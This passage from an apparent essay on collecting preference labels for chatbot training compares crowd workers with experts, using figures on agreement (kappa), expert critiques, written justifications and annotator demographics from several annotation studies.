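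Several crowd labels together can also come close to an expert's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3 percent of items, and on 96.3 percent of the items where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers (average kappa 0.65) more than the workers agreed with each other (0.47), as one would expect if the expert made fewer random mistakes. On a task like this, a developer could accept most unanimous labels and pay the expert to judge the rest.

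### Can an expert's critique close the gap?

Showing one expert critique to many crowd workers may not be a cheap way to get expert-quality labels. In MicroTalk, workers changed their answers more often in response to experts' arguments than to each other's, but this didn't make their answers clearly more accurate.

Even if crowd workers who read an expert's critique did reach the expert's label on a preference pair, the developer would gain little, because the expert has already judged the two answers in order to write the critique. If five crowd workers simply followed the critique, their agreement would make the label look better supported than it is.

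An expert's critique is worth more if it also helps crowd workers judge other pairs. For example, a pharmacist's note that an answer gave an adult dose for a child might teach workers to check the patient's age when judging later answers. To test this, a developer could have some workers read expert critiques of practice pairs and others read critiques by fellow workers, then compare both groups' judgments of new pairs with those of experts. Some practice critiques should contain a planted mistake, to measure how often workers follow an expert without checking.

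Experts' critiques may also be better than crowd workers', but the evidence from HelpSteer3-Preference is weak. Words about correctness, such as "inaccurate" or "missing", appeared in 62 percent of justifications for science prompts, 55 percent for code and 49 percent for general prompts. But science prompts give a chatbot more facts to get wrong, and counting words doesn't show whether the criticism was right. Asking experts for reasons may be safer than asking crowd workers, since people who know a subject well seem less likely to change their judgement when they have to explain it.

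Checking a critique requires knowledge of its exact subject, and some of OpenAI's contractors lacked that knowledge despite years of programming experience. A degree in a broadly relevant field may therefore not be enough, and a crowd worker with a reliable source could sometimes do better than an expert without one.

Crowd workers who write fuller reasons may be better annotators. MicroTalk got its best results by keeping only workers whose practice explanations were complex. But asking the same person to write more may not improve their labels. In Wu's experiment, people's justifications for answers they hadn't chosen were as long as their genuine ones. The HelpSteer datasets don't show whether writing more helps either. Justifications shrank from about 100 words to at most 50 between the second and third versions while kappa stayed almost the same, but both kappas were calculated after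 filtering. The developers could check whether the annotators whose judgements they discarded as outliers had written shorter justifications.

Reasons can also show why the two groups differ. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers rated supportive conversations and explained their ratings. In 48 percent of the conversations where the typical expert found a response dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. If several crowd workers rated each conversation, that figure could be high even if most of them agreed with the experts. But the explanations showed that the two groups consistently understood the terms differently, and adding an example of a dismissive response to the instructions might fix some of that.

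### When experts are the wrong people to ask

Experts often disagree with each other, especially about qualities that are hard to define. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 chatbot replies to people seeking emotional support. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe" but only 0.40 for "Endorse". Zhang and colleagues found a raw kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref, where half the labels come from experts, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, where all the labels come from crowd workers. The pairs and scales differed, so these figures don't show that experts agree less than crowd workers, but hiring experts didn't guarantee agreement.

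Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements to length, formatting, unclear requests and taste, and a degree doesn't help an annotator resolve any of these. It could make an annotator a worse judge of what a user needs. One MultiPref user asked what "Schrödinger's cat" meant, having overheard the term. One answer mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other referred more simply to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A physicist might prefer the first because it is more precise, while the user might only be able to follow the second.

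Choosing annotators for their skills also changes which countries they come from. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 57 percent of the general annotators were in the United States and 17 percent in Britain. Of the coding specialists, 25 percent were in the United States, 20 percent in India and 15 percent in Egypt. If tastes in tone or formatting differ between countries, a reward model could learn different tastes from the general and coding prompts.

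A developer can limit these problems by asking experts a narrower question. A pharmacist could check whether the doses in two answers are correct, and ordinary users could then choose between the answers that pass. The pharmacist would spend time only on what users can't judge, and their taste in prose would not affect the label.
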